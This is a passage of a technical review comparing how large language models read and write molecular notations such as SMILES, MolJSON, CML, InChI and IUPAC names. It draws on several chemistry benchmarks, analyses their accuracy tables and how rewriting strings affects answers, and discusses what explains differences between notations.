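| Input | Output MolJSON | Output SMILES | Output IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolJSON | – | 48.3% | 50.3% |
| SMILES | 92.3% | – | 43.5% |
| IUPAC name | 71.0% | 43.7% | – |

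The output notation matters much more than the input notation. Giving GPT-5 MolJSON instead of a name raised its accuracy at writing SMILES by less than 5 points. Asking it to turn a name into MolJSON instead of SMILES raised accuracy by 27 points. In a smaller test with 420 molecules, Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better when it wrote MolJSON.

A model must read a molecule correctly to translate it correctly, so its correct translations limit how many errors misreading can explain. GPT-5 converted 92.3% of the SMILES strings into the right MolJSON, which means it misread at most about 8% of them. It failed to name 56.5% of the same molecules, so most of those failures must have happened while it was working out the name. By the same reasoning, misread names can explain at most 29 of the 56 points that GPT-5 lost when it converted names into SMILES. The rest must come from errors in writing the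 SMILES.

This argument depends on the model reading a SMILES string the same way whatever it has to write next. Converting SMILES into MolJSON may need less understanding than naming, because the model can list the atoms in the order of the string and work out the branches and ring digits as it goes. When GPT-5 started from SMILES, it usually numbered the atoms a1, a2, a3 and so on. When it started from a name, it often used identifiers based on element symbols, and about 22% were descriptive ones such as "C_acyl".

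The MOL V2000 format, which lists atoms and bonds in numbered rows, is an extreme case. GPT-5-mini converted 81.7% of MOL files into the right MolJSON but only 15.0% into the right SMILES. Every correct MolJSON answer kept the atom numbers of the original file, so the model probably just copied the rows into a new layout.

Multiplying a reading score, $r$, by a writing score, $w$, doesn't predict GPT-5's translation results. In the MolJSON column, $w$ is the same for both inputs and cancels out, so the ratio of the reading scores for SMILES and names is

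$$\frac{r_{\text{SMILES}}}{r_{\text{name}}} = \frac{92.3}{71.0} \approx 1.30.$$

The other two columns give the same ratio indirectly, by comparing each input with MolJSON:

$$\frac{r_{\text{SMILES}}}{r_{\text{name}}} = \frac{43.5 / 50.3}{43.7 / 48.3} \approx 0.96.$$

SMILES is easier to read than names in the first calculation and slightly harder in the second. The calculations probably disagree because GPT-5 makes errors in both steps on the same molecules. If it misreads the name of a molecule that it couldn't have written in SMILES anyway, the misreading doesn't change the result in the SMILES column.

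### Designing a molecule to order

Runcie and colleagues tested writing alone with 494 open-ended design problems. Each asked for one fluorine, one chlorine and one bromine atom at given distances from each other, and most also specified the number, size and arrangement of rings. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy. Spiro rings share a single atom.

| Required structure | MolJSON | IUPAC name | SMILES |
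|---|---|---|---|
| No rings | 99.0% | 100.0% | 89.0% |
| One ring | 100.0% | 97.0% | 67.0% |
| Two separate rings | 96.0% | 70.0% | 64.0% |
| Two fused rings | 91.5% | 56.4% | 41.5% |
| Two spiro rings | 90.0% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| All problems | 95.3% | 76.3% | 64.0% |

Names worked better than SMILES here, although the two were about equally hard to write in translation. This is possibly because GPT-5 could choose a molecule that was easy to name, whereas a translation task fixes the molecule in advance, however awkward its name. In a simple chain, the numbers in the name also give the distances between attached atoms. In 1-bromo-3-chloro-5-fluoropentane, for example, the bromine and chlorine are (3 − 1) + 2 = 4 bonds apart.

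Larger molecules and molecules with rings were also harder to translate. For molecules without rings, GPT-5 wrote SMILES and names much less accurately as the number of atoms grew, while its accuracy with MolJSON fell least. The researchers found no particular structure that explained the SMILES errors, but SMILES answers had the largest share of invalid molecules.

GPT-5-mini almost never wrote a correct SELFIES string and never wrote a correct InChI. Out of 2,100 requests for a SELFIES string, the model left 1,033 blank and got 13 right, all of them unbranched chains without rings. Only 394 of its answers were valid. SELFIES guarantees validity only for strings made of its own symbols, and GPT-5-mini used others, such as a lower-case `[c]`. Out of 2,100 requests for an InChI, it produced 36 valid strings, none of them right, and 30 of them described methane.

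Part of MolJSON's lead in the writing tests may come from a setting that forced the model's reply to fit a template. For MolJSON, the template laid out the lists of atoms and bonds and explained some of the fields. For SMILES, it required only a piece of text, so it didn't prevent unclosed rings. The template can't account for MolJSON's lead in counting bonds, where MolJSON was only the input.

All the GPT-5 results were obtained with "low" reasoning effort and no tools. More reasoning might narrow the gaps, and a model with access to RDKit could use it to convert between most of these formats. The test molecules excluded salts and any structure with specified handedness, which MolJSON can't yet record.

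### Nine notations on eight tasks

Raja and colleagues extended an earlier comparison by Baker and colleagues, which did not include structured notations. They tested 14 models in 16 configurations, running two Qwen3 models both with and without reasoning mode. GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only commercial models, and three others specialised in chemistry. Reasoning mode made little difference to Qwen3, perhaps because most prompts already included an instruction to reason step by step.

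For each configuration and task, the researchers awarded a win to the top-scoring notation and to any that tied with it under the paired bootstrap. The table shows the number of wins out of 16 for five notations.

| Task | CML | MolJSON | InChI | Canonical SMILES | IUPAC name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count atoms of one element | 9 | 9 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Identify functional groups | 9 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
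| Estimate logP (preference for oil over water) | 2 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Estimate polar surface area | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Count hydrogen-bond donors | 13 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Count hydrogen-bond acceptors | 8 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 3 |
| Match a molecule to a description | 1 | 3 | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Decide whether two strings denote one molecule | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Recognise tautomers | 13 | 12 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
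| Recognise protonation states | 6 | 7 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Write a molecule from a description | 0 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 81 | 75 | 72 | 66 | 64 |

Isomeric SMILES had 63 wins, randomised SMILES 38, DeepSMILES 30 and SELFIES 13.

The counting tasks show most clearly why structured notations do well. InChI begins with the molecular formula, and CML and MolJSON give each atom its own entry. GPT-5.4-Mini counted atoms with 100% accuracy from InChI and MolJSON, 81.5% from canonical SMILES and 40.5% from SELFIES, in which some atom symbols stand for numbers instead of atoms.

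CML gave better results than MolJSON, the other structured notation, on hydrogen-bond donors. A donor is usually a nitrogen or oxygen atom with a hydrogen attached. CML gives the number of hydrogens on each atom, while MolJSON mostly leaves the reader to work it out. GPT-5.4-Mini scored 98.0% with CML, 79.5% with MolJSON and 81.0% with canonical SMILES, so an explicit graph didn't help this model when the hydrogen counts were missing. The smaller Qwen3-4B did better with MolJSON (52.0%) than with SMILES (30.0%), but much better still with CML (78.5%). Acceptors are mostly nitrogen and oxygen atoms, with or without hydrogens, so InChI's formula gives a good first estimate of their number.

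Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen and usually of a double bond. CML and MolJSON list bonds explicitly, which makes this shift easier to find. InChI also did well. Some tautomers share the same InChI because the notation can assign a mobile hydrogen to two atoms jointly.

IUPAC names lead in matching molecules to descriptions because they use the same kind of language as the descriptions. In this task, the model reads an expert's description and chooses among four molecules, including a wrong one with the same core structure as the right answer. The descriptions often contain fragments of systematic names, so part of the task may be matching words. The test had only 78 questions, so ties were common. For example, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 100% with isomeric SMILES and 96.2% with names, and both count as wins. When the four molecules were given as long CML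 listings, most of the smaller models did about as well as guessing, though GPT-5.4-Mini reached 92.3%.

Extra training on chemistry seems to make models more dependent on SMILES. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B counted atoms correctly from InChI 27.5% of the time, compared with 89.5% for Qwen2.5-14B, the general model it was built from. The related model ChemDFM-R-14B wrote the right molecule from a description 37.6% of the time in canonical SMILES, but 0.8% in MolJSON and never in CML or InChI.

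The specialised models' gains over Qwen2.5-14B are harder to interpret. On the yes/no question about tautomers, Qwen2.5-14B scored 10.0% with canonical SMILES, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, so ChemDFM-v2.0's higher score of 65.6% partly reflects better formatting.

### How firm is the ranking?

Raja and colleagues report that CML has the top score in 81 combinations of model and task. That is 46% of the 176 combinations in their table, which covers 16 configurations and has 11 task columns. They give the total as 128, which would make CML's share 63%, but that figure is based on eight tasks and counts the estimation of four chemical properties as one task, while the table counts it as four. Ties also inflate the totals. The nine notations have 502 wins between them, almost three for each combination.

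If we average the wins for the four properties and count them as a single task, CML has about 59 wins, MolJSON 58, canonical SMILES 50 and InChI 47. The top two stay the same, but SMILES moves ahead of InChI.

The task of deciding whether two strings denote the same molecule is a more serious problem. With six of the nine notations, including canonical SMILES, InChI and IUPAC names, most configurations scored about 25% on this yes/no question, where guessing would score about 50%. Capable models probably wouldn't do that badly unless something was wrong with the pairs or their labels. GPT-5.4-Mini's best result, 44.0% with CML, counts as a win even though it is also below 50%.

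Some of the pairs also differ only in the arrangement of atoms in space, such as a molecule and its mirror image. MolJSON has no field for this, and the CML example in the paper doesn't record it either, so the two notations that lead this task appear to lack information that some of its questions require. Excluding this task, InChI has the most wins (71), followed by CML (67), canonical SMILES (66), IUPAC names (64), isomeric SMILES (63) and MolJSON (62). The claim that structured notations are best overall therefore depends on this one task, but the bond-counting results independently support their advantage in particular structural tasks.

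### Can names and SELFIES express charge?

A molecule's protonation state depends on how many hydrogen ions it has gained or lost. In SMILES, acetic acid becomes `CC(=O)[O-]` after losing a hydrogen ion, and the `-` marks the charge. Canonical and isomeric SMILES had the most wins on the protonation-state task, but several other notations were close behind. GPT-5.4-Mini scored at least 96% with every notation except IUPAC names and SELFIES, where it scored 51.0% and 50.0%.

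IUPAC names and SELFIES can both represent ions, although Raja and colleagues attribute these two low scores to the notations themselves, stating that IUPAC names are neutral by definition and that the valence rules of SELFIES exclude charge. The ion of acetic acid, for example, is "ethanoate" in IUPAC and ends in `[O-1]` in SELFIES. In IUPAC names, the ending *-ium* marks a positive charge. When Runcie and colleagues gave GPT-5 a name containing "pyrazol-2-ium", it put the charge on the right nitrogen atom in MolJSON.

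The low scores need another explanation. Half the pairs were different protonation states of one molecule, so a model that answered "no" every time would score 50%. Models might do this if they treated any difference between two names as proof of different molecules, or if the conversion to names had dropped the charge, making the two names identical.

The results for tautomers suggest that charge is only part of the explanation. Tautomers need not differ in charge, yet 11 of the 16 configurations also scored between 49% and 53% on them when given IUPAC names. ChemDFM-R-14B scored 91.6%, so the names evidently contained enough information to answer most of the questions.

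### Two verdicts on writing MolJSON

The two studies got different results for MolJSON as an output format. GPT-5 wrote it more reliably than SMILES or names, but in MolRepBench it did worse than both when the model had to write a molecule from an expert's description. The table shows GPT-5.4-Mini's results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

| Notation | Valid molecules | Correct molecules | Correct among valid |
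|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical SMILES | 91.6% | 30.4% | 33% |
| IUPAC name | 34.8% | 26.0% | 75% |
| MolJSON | 41.6% | 20.4% | 49% |
| CML | 43.6% | 15.6% | 36% |

GPT-5.4-Mini's main problem with MolJSON was producing valid molecules. The prompt included a warning that output was limited and an instruction to keep reasoning brief, which may have been particularly harmful for such a long format. Among valid answers, those in MolJSON were correct more often than those in SMILES, but the molecules the model finished may have been the easier ones.

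Runcie and colleagues also specified structures exactly, whereas these descriptions use chemical language that overlaps with IUPAC names. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best with names, at 33.2%, compared with 16.0% for SMILES and 11.2% for MolJSON. MolJSON therefore seems a good output format when the model has the exact structure and enough room to write it out, but a poor one for short answers based on loose descriptions.

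### Results for newer models

A third benchmark, *ChemDIRT* (Inae, Gunn and colleagues, 2026), includes the newest models in these comparisons. It tested 23 models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 4,484 examples. It compares SMILES with IUPAC names but includes no structured notation such as MolJSON or CML.

Neither chemical names nor SMILES were consistently better. Among the gaps Inae and colleagues highlight, Kale-Chem, a chemistry model, was 27.3 points more accurate at recognising equivalent molecules when given names instead of SMILES. Names also made Mistral 16.3 points more accurate at counting rings, but Llama 2 scored 13.3 points higher with SMILES when judging chemical similarity.

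The wording of the prompt could matter far more than the notation. On ClinTox, the toxicity dataset, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 23.6% and 89.9% on four versions of the same question, and Llama 3 scored between 9.5% and 90.5%. About 90.5% of the molecules have the more common label, so Llama 3 probably gave every molecule that label under one wording and the other label under another.

The benchmark also leaves models little room to reason, limiting most answers to 128 tokens, or 256 for models that show their reasoning. By comparison, GPT-5 used an average of 1,854 tokens to count bonds in a SMILES string. Claude Sonnet 5 counted carbon atoms correctly only 13.0% of the time, averaged over SMILES and names, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76.5% on MolRepBench's atom-counting questions with canonical SMILES. The two tests use different molecules, but the token limit probably explains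 much of the difference. GPT-5.6 Luna's translation scores, 15.8% from names to SMILES and 9.0% in the other direction, are likewise a poor guide to what it could do with a higher limit.

Inae and colleagues report that ChemDFM-R wrote a name that denoted the right molecule 72.2% of the time and matched the reference name exactly 51.8% of the time. A grader that compared only the text would therefore have rejected more than a quarter of its correct names.

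Some models could also read a drawing of the molecule instead of a string. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the right SMILES from drawings 63.3% of the time and the right IUPAC name 68.7%, even within the token limit. GPT-5.6 Luna was right about 12% of the time on each. The corresponding tests of structured notations covered only older models, the latest being GPT-5.4-Mini.

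## Does rewriting a molecule within one notation change the answer?

Rewriting a SMILES string as another SMILES string for the same molecule often changes a language model's answer, but how much depends on the task and the kind of rewriting. This is a narrower test than comparing SMILES with MolJSON, because both strings follow the same rules. The tokens still change, and the new string may be less familiar to the model than the canonical one.

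In *MolecularIQ*, Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues (2026) use nicotinamide, a form of vitamin B3, to show different ways of writing the same molecule. Its ring has five carbons and one nitrogen, with a small side group attached to one of the carbons. The first four strings below are from the paper, and the last is the same molecule with the hydrogens written out.

| Version | SMILES | What changes |
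|---|---|---|
| Canonical | `NC(=O)c1cccnc1` | – |
| Randomised | `c1(cccnc1)C(N)=O` | The starting atom and route |
| New ring number | `NC(=O)c8cccnc8` | The digit that closes the ring |
| Kekulé form | `NC(=O)C1=CC=CN=C1` | Alternating double bonds replace the lower-case letters |
| Explicit hydrogens | `[NH2]C(=O)c1[cH][cH][cH]n[cH]1` | Hydrogens appear in brackets |

Some of these rewritings are harder to read than others. Changing a ring number changes only an arbitrary label, and writing out the hydrogens adds information. Starting from a different atom can move bonded atoms apart in the string. In the randomised string, for example, the side group's carbon comes after the whole ring, although it is bonded to the first atom.

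### ChemIQ and the effect of reasoning

Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), who later designed MolJSON, compared canonical and randomised strings in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*. The paper introduced ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 short-answer questions. The tasks include counting carbon atoms, naming molecules, predicting reaction products and working out a structure from spectroscopic data. The models had no access to chemistry software.

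Reasoning models answered 50% to 57% of the questions correctly at their highest settings, compared with 3% to 7% for non-reasoning models. The table shows OpenAI's models, including o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Average output tokens | All questions | Counting carbons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33 | 6.9% | 4% |
| o3-mini, low | 1,635 | 27.2% | 70% |
| o3-mini, medium | 7,606 | 43.4% | 80% |
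| o3-mini, high | 19,148 | 56.7% | 92% |

The comparison puts GPT-4o at a disadvantage because the counting prompt required an integer without comments. GPT-4o answered in about two tokens, while o3-mini could reason before it replied. Part of the difference may come from the chance to write out intermediate steps, which a different prompt could have given GPT-4o too.

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 12.6% with a reasoning budget of 128 tokens to 54.8% with 8,192, but larger budgets added almost nothing. It used few of the extra tokens, so longer reasoning might still have helped. DeepSeek R1 scored 23.5%, or 50.2% when a program extracted its answers from badly formatted replies.

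All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Bartmann and colleagues already describe many of ChemIQ's tasks as saturated.

### Canonical and randomised strings

Four of the ChemIQ tasks use both canonical and randomised strings. Each cell below gives accuracy with canonical strings, then with randomised ones. Gemini ran with its largest reasoning budget.

| Task | Molecules | o3-mini, high | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek R1 |
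|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count the bonds between two atoms | 54 | 88.9% / 55.6% | 72.2% / 53.7% | 66.7% / 51.9% |
| Match the atoms of two strings | 92 | 62.0% / 50.0% | 53.3% / 39.1% | 56.5% / 52.2% |
| Write an IUPAC name | 100 | 29% / 28% | 44% / 33% | 30% / 10% |
| Predict a reaction product | 45 | 55.6% / 64.4% | 62.2% / 48.9% | 53.3% / 37.8% |

Runcie and colleagues report that bond-counting accuracy fell by approximately 40% in relative terms for every version of o3-mini. In percentage points, it fell by 17 at low reasoning effort and by 33 at medium and high.

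Chance can't easily explain a drop of that size. At high effort, o3-mini was right on 48 of the 54 canonical strings and 30 of the randomised ones. It got only six canonical strings wrong, so at most six molecules can have flipped in favour of the randomised version, and at most 24 the other way. McNemar's statistic is therefore at least

$$\frac{(24-6)^2}{24+6} = 10.8,$$

well above the usual threshold of 3.84.

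The canonical strings contained a shortcut, however. An asterisk marked each of the two atoms in question, and every canonical string began with one of them. The position of the other asterisk then hinted at the distance. Take a chain with six bonds between the marked atoms:

| Starting point | String | Count from one asterisk to the other |
|---|---|---|
| A marked atom | `*CCC(C)CC*` | 6 |
| Inside the chain | `C(C*)C(C)CC*` | 4 |

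The count includes every atom after the first asterisk, up to and including the second, but skips the side branch `(C)`. It gives the right answer for the upper string but the wrong one for the lower string, where the path runs back through atoms printed before the first asterisk. The fall in accuracy therefore reflects both the loss of this shortcut and any greater difficulty in reading randomised strings. At high effort, o3-mini also used about 50% more tokens on the randomised versions (15,698 instead of 10,349).

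Matching atoms is a stricter test of whether a model can follow the structure. The model receives two strings for one molecule, numbers the atoms in each by position, and has to match each atom's number in one string to its number in the other. With numbering from zero, the ring atoms of nicotinamide are 3 to 8 in the canonical string and 0 to 5 in the randomised one. They come in the same order, so a model could match them by aligning the shared characters `cccnc`, without working out the graph.

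Runcie and colleagues made such overlaps more common in half of the matching questions. They started each string from a random atom but followed the canonical rules from there, which tend to list parts of the molecule in the same order. In their discussion, they report that o3-mini's accuracy at high effort was 69% on these strings and 52% on fully randomised ones, but their full results give 62.0% and 50.0%.

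### Naming a rewritten molecule

At high effort, o3-mini's naming scores on canonical and randomised strings differed by only one point, but the result differed for 25% of the molecules. The model named 29 molecules correctly from canonical strings and 28 from randomised ones, but only 16 from both. Thirteen were correct only from the canonical string and 12 only from the randomised one.

Random variation could account for much of this. Runcie and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times and found that o3-mini at high effort answered 33% of the questions correctly in all five runs, 29% in none, and 38% in one to four. A question answered correctly in one or four runs has different results in 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs, and a question answered correctly in two or three runs has different results in 6. Two runs on identical prompts would therefore differ on about 15% to 23% of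 all the questions. Naming may be more or less noisy than the average task, so it is unclear how many of the 25 flips the rewriting caused.

The small gap was also peculiar to o3-mini. Gemini lost 11 points on the same molecules and DeepSeek R1 lost 20.

Even o3-mini did much worse with randomised strings than with canonical ones on molecules built to test functional groups, the clusters of atoms that give a molecule its chemical character. Each of these 30 molecules had six different groups attached to a benzene ring. At high reasoning effort, the model named 83.3% correctly from canonical strings and 30.0% from randomised ones. When the ring carried only three halogen atoms, accuracy fell much less, from 100% to 90%.

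A halogen is a single atom, so its spelling never changes. Larger groups can be spelled differently after rewriting. In nicotinamide, for example, the side group is `NC(=O)` in one string and `C(N)=O` in the other. The results are consistent with o3-mini recognising groups partly by their usual spelling. But the molecules with halogens had half as many groups to place, which may have made them easier in either form.

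### MolecularIQ

MolecularIQ covers more rewritings and more models. Bartmann and colleagues tested 38 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 5,111 questions about 849 molecules. For each question, the model had to count a feature such as rings, give the positions of the atoms involved, or produce a molecule that meets given requirements. RDKit supplies or checks every answer, and each score is the average of three runs.

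The table shows three of the best models on the two tasks that involve reading a string. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from OpenAI, run here at high reasoning effort.

| Model and task | Canonical | Randomised | Canonical, Kekulé | Randomised, Kekulé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, count | 49.5% | 47.2% | 42.5% | 41.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, list atoms | 47.2% | 43.6% | 36.5% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3-235B, count | 38.0% | 39.2% | 36.5% | 27.5% |
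| Qwen3-235B, list atoms | 38.5% | 37.5% | 25.6% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, count | 37.6% | 38.5% | 33.6% | 28.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, list atoms | 34.6% | 33.8% | 18.9% | 14.4% |

Changing the starting atom and route had little effect here. Bartmann and colleagues write that every kind of rewriting lowered the accuracy of all ten top models, but their detailed results show that four of the ten counted slightly better with randomised strings. Most of the differences are small compared with the standard errors, which are 1 to 2 points per score.

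Losses were much larger with the Kekulé form, especially when models had to list atoms. This is possibly because lower-case letters show directly which atoms are aromatic, whereas a reader of the Kekulé form has to infer this from the pattern of double bonds. Bartmann and colleagues found that models relied on the lower-case convention in some of the reasoning they examined.

These comparisons are not paired, because each molecule was randomly assigned one form. Each form should have gone to half the molecules, but judging by the standard errors, the Kekulé groups seem to contain only a little over a third as many questions as the corresponding aromatic groups. Molecules without aromatic rings look the same in both forms, so the researchers may have left them all in the aromatic groups. If so, the Kekulé groups contain only molecules with aromatic rings, which may be harder in either form,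 so the table may overstate the effect of the form.

Renumbering the rings allows a cleaner comparison, because Bartmann and colleagues report results for both the original and renumbered strings of molecules with rings. They replaced the ring numbers with random values between 1 and 100. At high effort, GPT-OSS-120B's counting accuracy fell from 43.7% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-235B's fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. The smaller GPT-OSS-20B fell from 36.1% to 19.5% at high effort, but only from 25.0% to 23.5% at medium effort.

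It is odd that the higher-effort setting is so much more fragile. Even on the benchmark's ordinary counting questions, GPT-OSS-20B gave a usable integer only 76.9% of the time at high effort, compared with 88.9% at medium. The new numbers may have caused more of its long answers to end without a usable integer, rather than making the molecules harder to understand.

### Do rewritten strings have similar internal representations?

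Researchers can also compare what happens inside a model instead of comparing its answers. Ganeeva, Khrabrov and colleagues (2025) do this with AMORE, a retrieval test they describe in *Measuring Chemical LLM robustness to molecular representations*. They average a model's hidden states over a string to get one list of numbers, called an embedding. For each original string $x_i$, they then look for the closest embedding among the rewritten strings $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$ of all the molecules. The score is the share of molecules for which the closest match is the right one:

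$$\mathrm{Acc@1} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \lVert e(x_i) - e(x'_i)\rVert < \lVert e(x_i) - e(x'_j)\rVert \text{ for all } j \neq i\,\},$$

where $e(x)$ is the embedding of $x$ and # counts the molecules that meet the condition.

The twelve models are small, with 6 million to 770 million parameters, and none is a modern chat model. The table gives results for three of them on 3,300 molecules from ChEBI-20, a dataset of molecules with written descriptions. Text+Chem T5 was trained on both text and molecules, PubChemDeBERTa is specialised for molecules, and SciFive was trained only on general text and biomedical abstracts. The second column gives the number of token edits needed to turn one string into the other, divided by the length of the original string.

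| Rewriting | Edits per token | Text+Chem T5 | PubChemDeBERTa | SciFive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New ring numbers | 0.04 | 96.7% | 96.4% | 98.5% |
| Kekulé form | 0.46 | 76.8% | 53.6% | 48.2% |
| RDKit's canonical form | 0.53 | 63.0% | 32.8% | 29.7% |
| Randomised | 0.65 | 46.9% | 22.3% | 22.6% |
| Explicit hydrogens | 2.23 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Retrieval gets worse as the strings become less alike. SciFive did best on rewritten ring numbers despite having no special training on SMILES, so a high score can come from similar strings rather than knowledge of chemistry. Ganeeva and colleagues also tested 918 molecules with the same formula, C9H12N2O, which makes the wrong candidates more similar to the right one. On this set, Text+Chem T5's accuracy on randomised strings fell to 15.8%.

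Writing hydrogens explicitly roughly doubled the average string length, from 79 to 153 characters, and introduced tokens such as "CH" that were rare in the models' training data. Either tokenisation or a lack of training on such strings could therefore explain the poor scores.

Different embeddings don't have to produce different answers. Suppose a classifier computes its prediction as $w \cdot e(x)$, where $w$ is a fixed list of weights. Rewriting the string changes the prediction by

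$$w \cdot \bigl(e(x') - e(x)\bigr),$$

which is zero if the embedding moves only in directions that the classifier ignores. The two embeddings could then be far apart, and the retrieval test would count a failure, although the answer stayed the same. The choice of distance matters as well. For a version of Text+Chem T5 trained on augmented data, replacing ordinary distance with the inner product lowered accuracy on randomised strings from 51.2% to 13.8%.

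Ganeeva and colleagues therefore also checked the models' outputs. They had Text+Chem T5 describe each molecule and scored the descriptions with METEOR, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference. The score was 0.600 with new ring numbers, 0.515 with canonical strings, 0.499 with randomised ones and 0.314 with explicit hydrogens. Changes in retrieval and description quality had a correlation above 0.7 across models and rewritings. But descriptions from strings with explicit hydrogens kept about half their score, while retrieval almost completely failed. Matching words also raise the METEOR score when a description is chemically wrong, so neither measure can replace checking whether the answers are correct.

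Rewriting did have large effects on answers in prediction tests, where the researchers trained models on the original strings and tested them on rewritten ones. With explicit hydrogens, the error in predicting solubility rose from 0.87 to 7.93. On a yes/no task about whether molecules block a particular enzyme, PubChemDeBERTa's accuracy dropped from about 80% to 38%. Renumbering the rings had much less effect.

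### Parsing or pattern recognition?

Bartmann and colleagues argue that the choice of string shouldn't affect a model that truly reasons over structure, so a drop in accuracy on non-canonical strings indicates memorised patterns. The argument holds only for a model that never misreads a string. Randomised strings can have longer branches and put more characters between bonded atoms, so a model that follows the rules of SMILES could still misread them more often. A drop in accuracy is evidence of imperfect reading, but it doesn't by itself identify the cause.

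There is good evidence that reasoning models parse strings to some extent. At high effort, o3-mini matched all the atoms in half of the fully randomised pairs, including molecules with up to 24 atoms. Guessing can't explain this, since even ten atoms can be paired in 3.6 million ways. When a MolecularIQ prompt asked about only one feature, the ten best models together counted it correctly about 44% of the time. They also listed the right atoms for three quarters of those correct counts, so most were probably not guesses.

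Models also use surface patterns, some of which are sound. A summary of o3-mini's reasoning shows it counting rings by tracking the digits that open and close them, which works for any valid string because each matching pair closes one ring. Other shortcuts, such as using lower-case letters to find aromatic atoms, depend on how the string is written. Bartmann and colleagues also found models reading a molecule's handedness directly from the symbols `@` and `@@`, which is wrong because the correct symbol depends on the order in which the string lists the neighbouring atoms.

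More reasoning can make up for an unfamiliar string when the task is small enough. On the benzene rings with three halogens, o3-mini scored 80% with canonical strings and 40% with randomised ones at low reasoning effort, 95% and 75% at medium, and 100% and 90% at high. The gap shrank from 40 points to 10, though there were only 20 molecules. On the bond-counting questions, which used larger molecules and offered a shortcut in the canonical strings, the gap was still 33 points at high effort.

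## What explains the differences between molecular notations?

On questions about structure, models do better with some notations than others mainly because those notations show the relevant facts more explicitly. Training-data frequency also matters, most clearly when a model mistakes a rare notation for a faulty version of a common one. Tokenisation can strongly affect how well a model learns a notation, but it doesn't explain why general-purpose models do better with some notations than with others. The most useful evidence comes from comparisons that change only one or two of these factors.

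### Predicting laboratory properties

*Molecular String Representation Preferences in Pretrained LLMs* (Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) compared five notations on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. The models predicted properties that chemists had measured in the laboratory. Three of the five datasets had yes/no answers: whether a molecule passes from the blood into the brain (BBBP), blocks an enzyme involved in Alzheimer's disease (BACE) or is toxic (ClinTox). The other two had numerical answers: solubility in water (ESOL) and the energy change when a molecule dissolves (FreeSolv). The test sets contained 65 to 194 molecules.

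Without worked examples, IUPAC names gave the best score in 8 of the 20 model-dataset combinations, InChI in 8 and SMILES in 4. The table shows the four models' average scores, first without examples and then with five. On BBBP and BACE, guessing scores about 50 and a perfect model scores 100. The ESOL figure is a typical error, so lower is better.

| Notation | BBBP | BACE | ESOL error |
|---|---|---|---|
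| IUPAC name | 69.5 / 81.9 | 55.9 / 76.7 | 1.41 / 0.95 |
| InChI | 69.8 / 78.9 | 55.6 / 74.1 | 1.35 / 0.93 |
| SMILES | 63.3 / 76.9 | 54.1 / 70.0 | 1.54 / 1.12 |
| DeepSMILES | 56.2 / 73.3 | 50.5 / 75.3 | 1.91 / 1.25 |
| SELFIES | 54.1 / 71.9 | 50.9 / 73.7 | 1.71 / 1.27 |

A significance test that pooled all the models and datasets confirmed the advantage of names and InChI over SMILES when the prompt had no examples. With five examples, only the advantage of names remained significant. SMILES strings do contain enough information for these tasks, since MolTRES, a model with special training on SMILES, scores 96.1 on BBBP.

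Raja and colleagues object that these datasets are probably in the models' training data. However, the datasets supply molecules as SMILES, so remembered answers should have favoured SMILES, and the result was the opposite. A more specific weakness is that some of the names used for BACE may be wrong, because PubChem had no name for half of the molecules and Baker and colleagues used names generated by a neural network instead.

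Predictions from SELFIES and DeepSMILES improved greatly with five examples, and on BACE both notations overtook SMILES. The models may have quickly learned to read these rare notations. They could also have based their predictions on the examples' measured values without reading the strings, because each prompt included the training molecules most similar to the one in question, along with their values. On FreeSolv, GPT-4o's error fell from 12.24 to 1.57 with SELFIES and from 3.82 to 1.58 with SMILES. We would expect such similar final errors if the predictions relied mainly on the examples' values. Replacing the example strings with meaningless labels would show how much the strings contribute.

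DeepSMILES also gave three of the four models their best ClinTox score with five examples, about 70. Baker and colleagues call these scores deceptive. They found that models often answered "no" because they took the strings for corrupted SMILES, and only 13 of the 143 molecules are toxic. This explanation is incomplete. For yes/no answers, the score (the area under the ROC curve) is the average of the accuracies on toxic and non-toxic molecules:

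$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{toxic}} + \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{non-toxic}}\right).$$

A model that always answers "no" therefore scores 50. Each toxic molecule a model correctly identifies adds $100/(2 \times 13)$, or about 3.8 points, so five or six molecules could account for the difference between 50 and 70.

### Atoms hidden inside tokens

Baker and colleagues give an example in which tokenisation may have caused an error. GPT-4o miscounted the carbon atoms in `NNc1nncc2ccccc12`, which its tokeniser splits into nine tokens.

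| Token | NN | c | 1 | nn | cc | 2 | cc | ccc | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbons | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Running total | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 |

The molecule's eight carbons are spread across only four tokens. The split also obscures the rings. The token `2` opens a ring at the second carbon of the preceding `cc`, and the final `12` closes rings 1 and 2 instead of meaning twelve.

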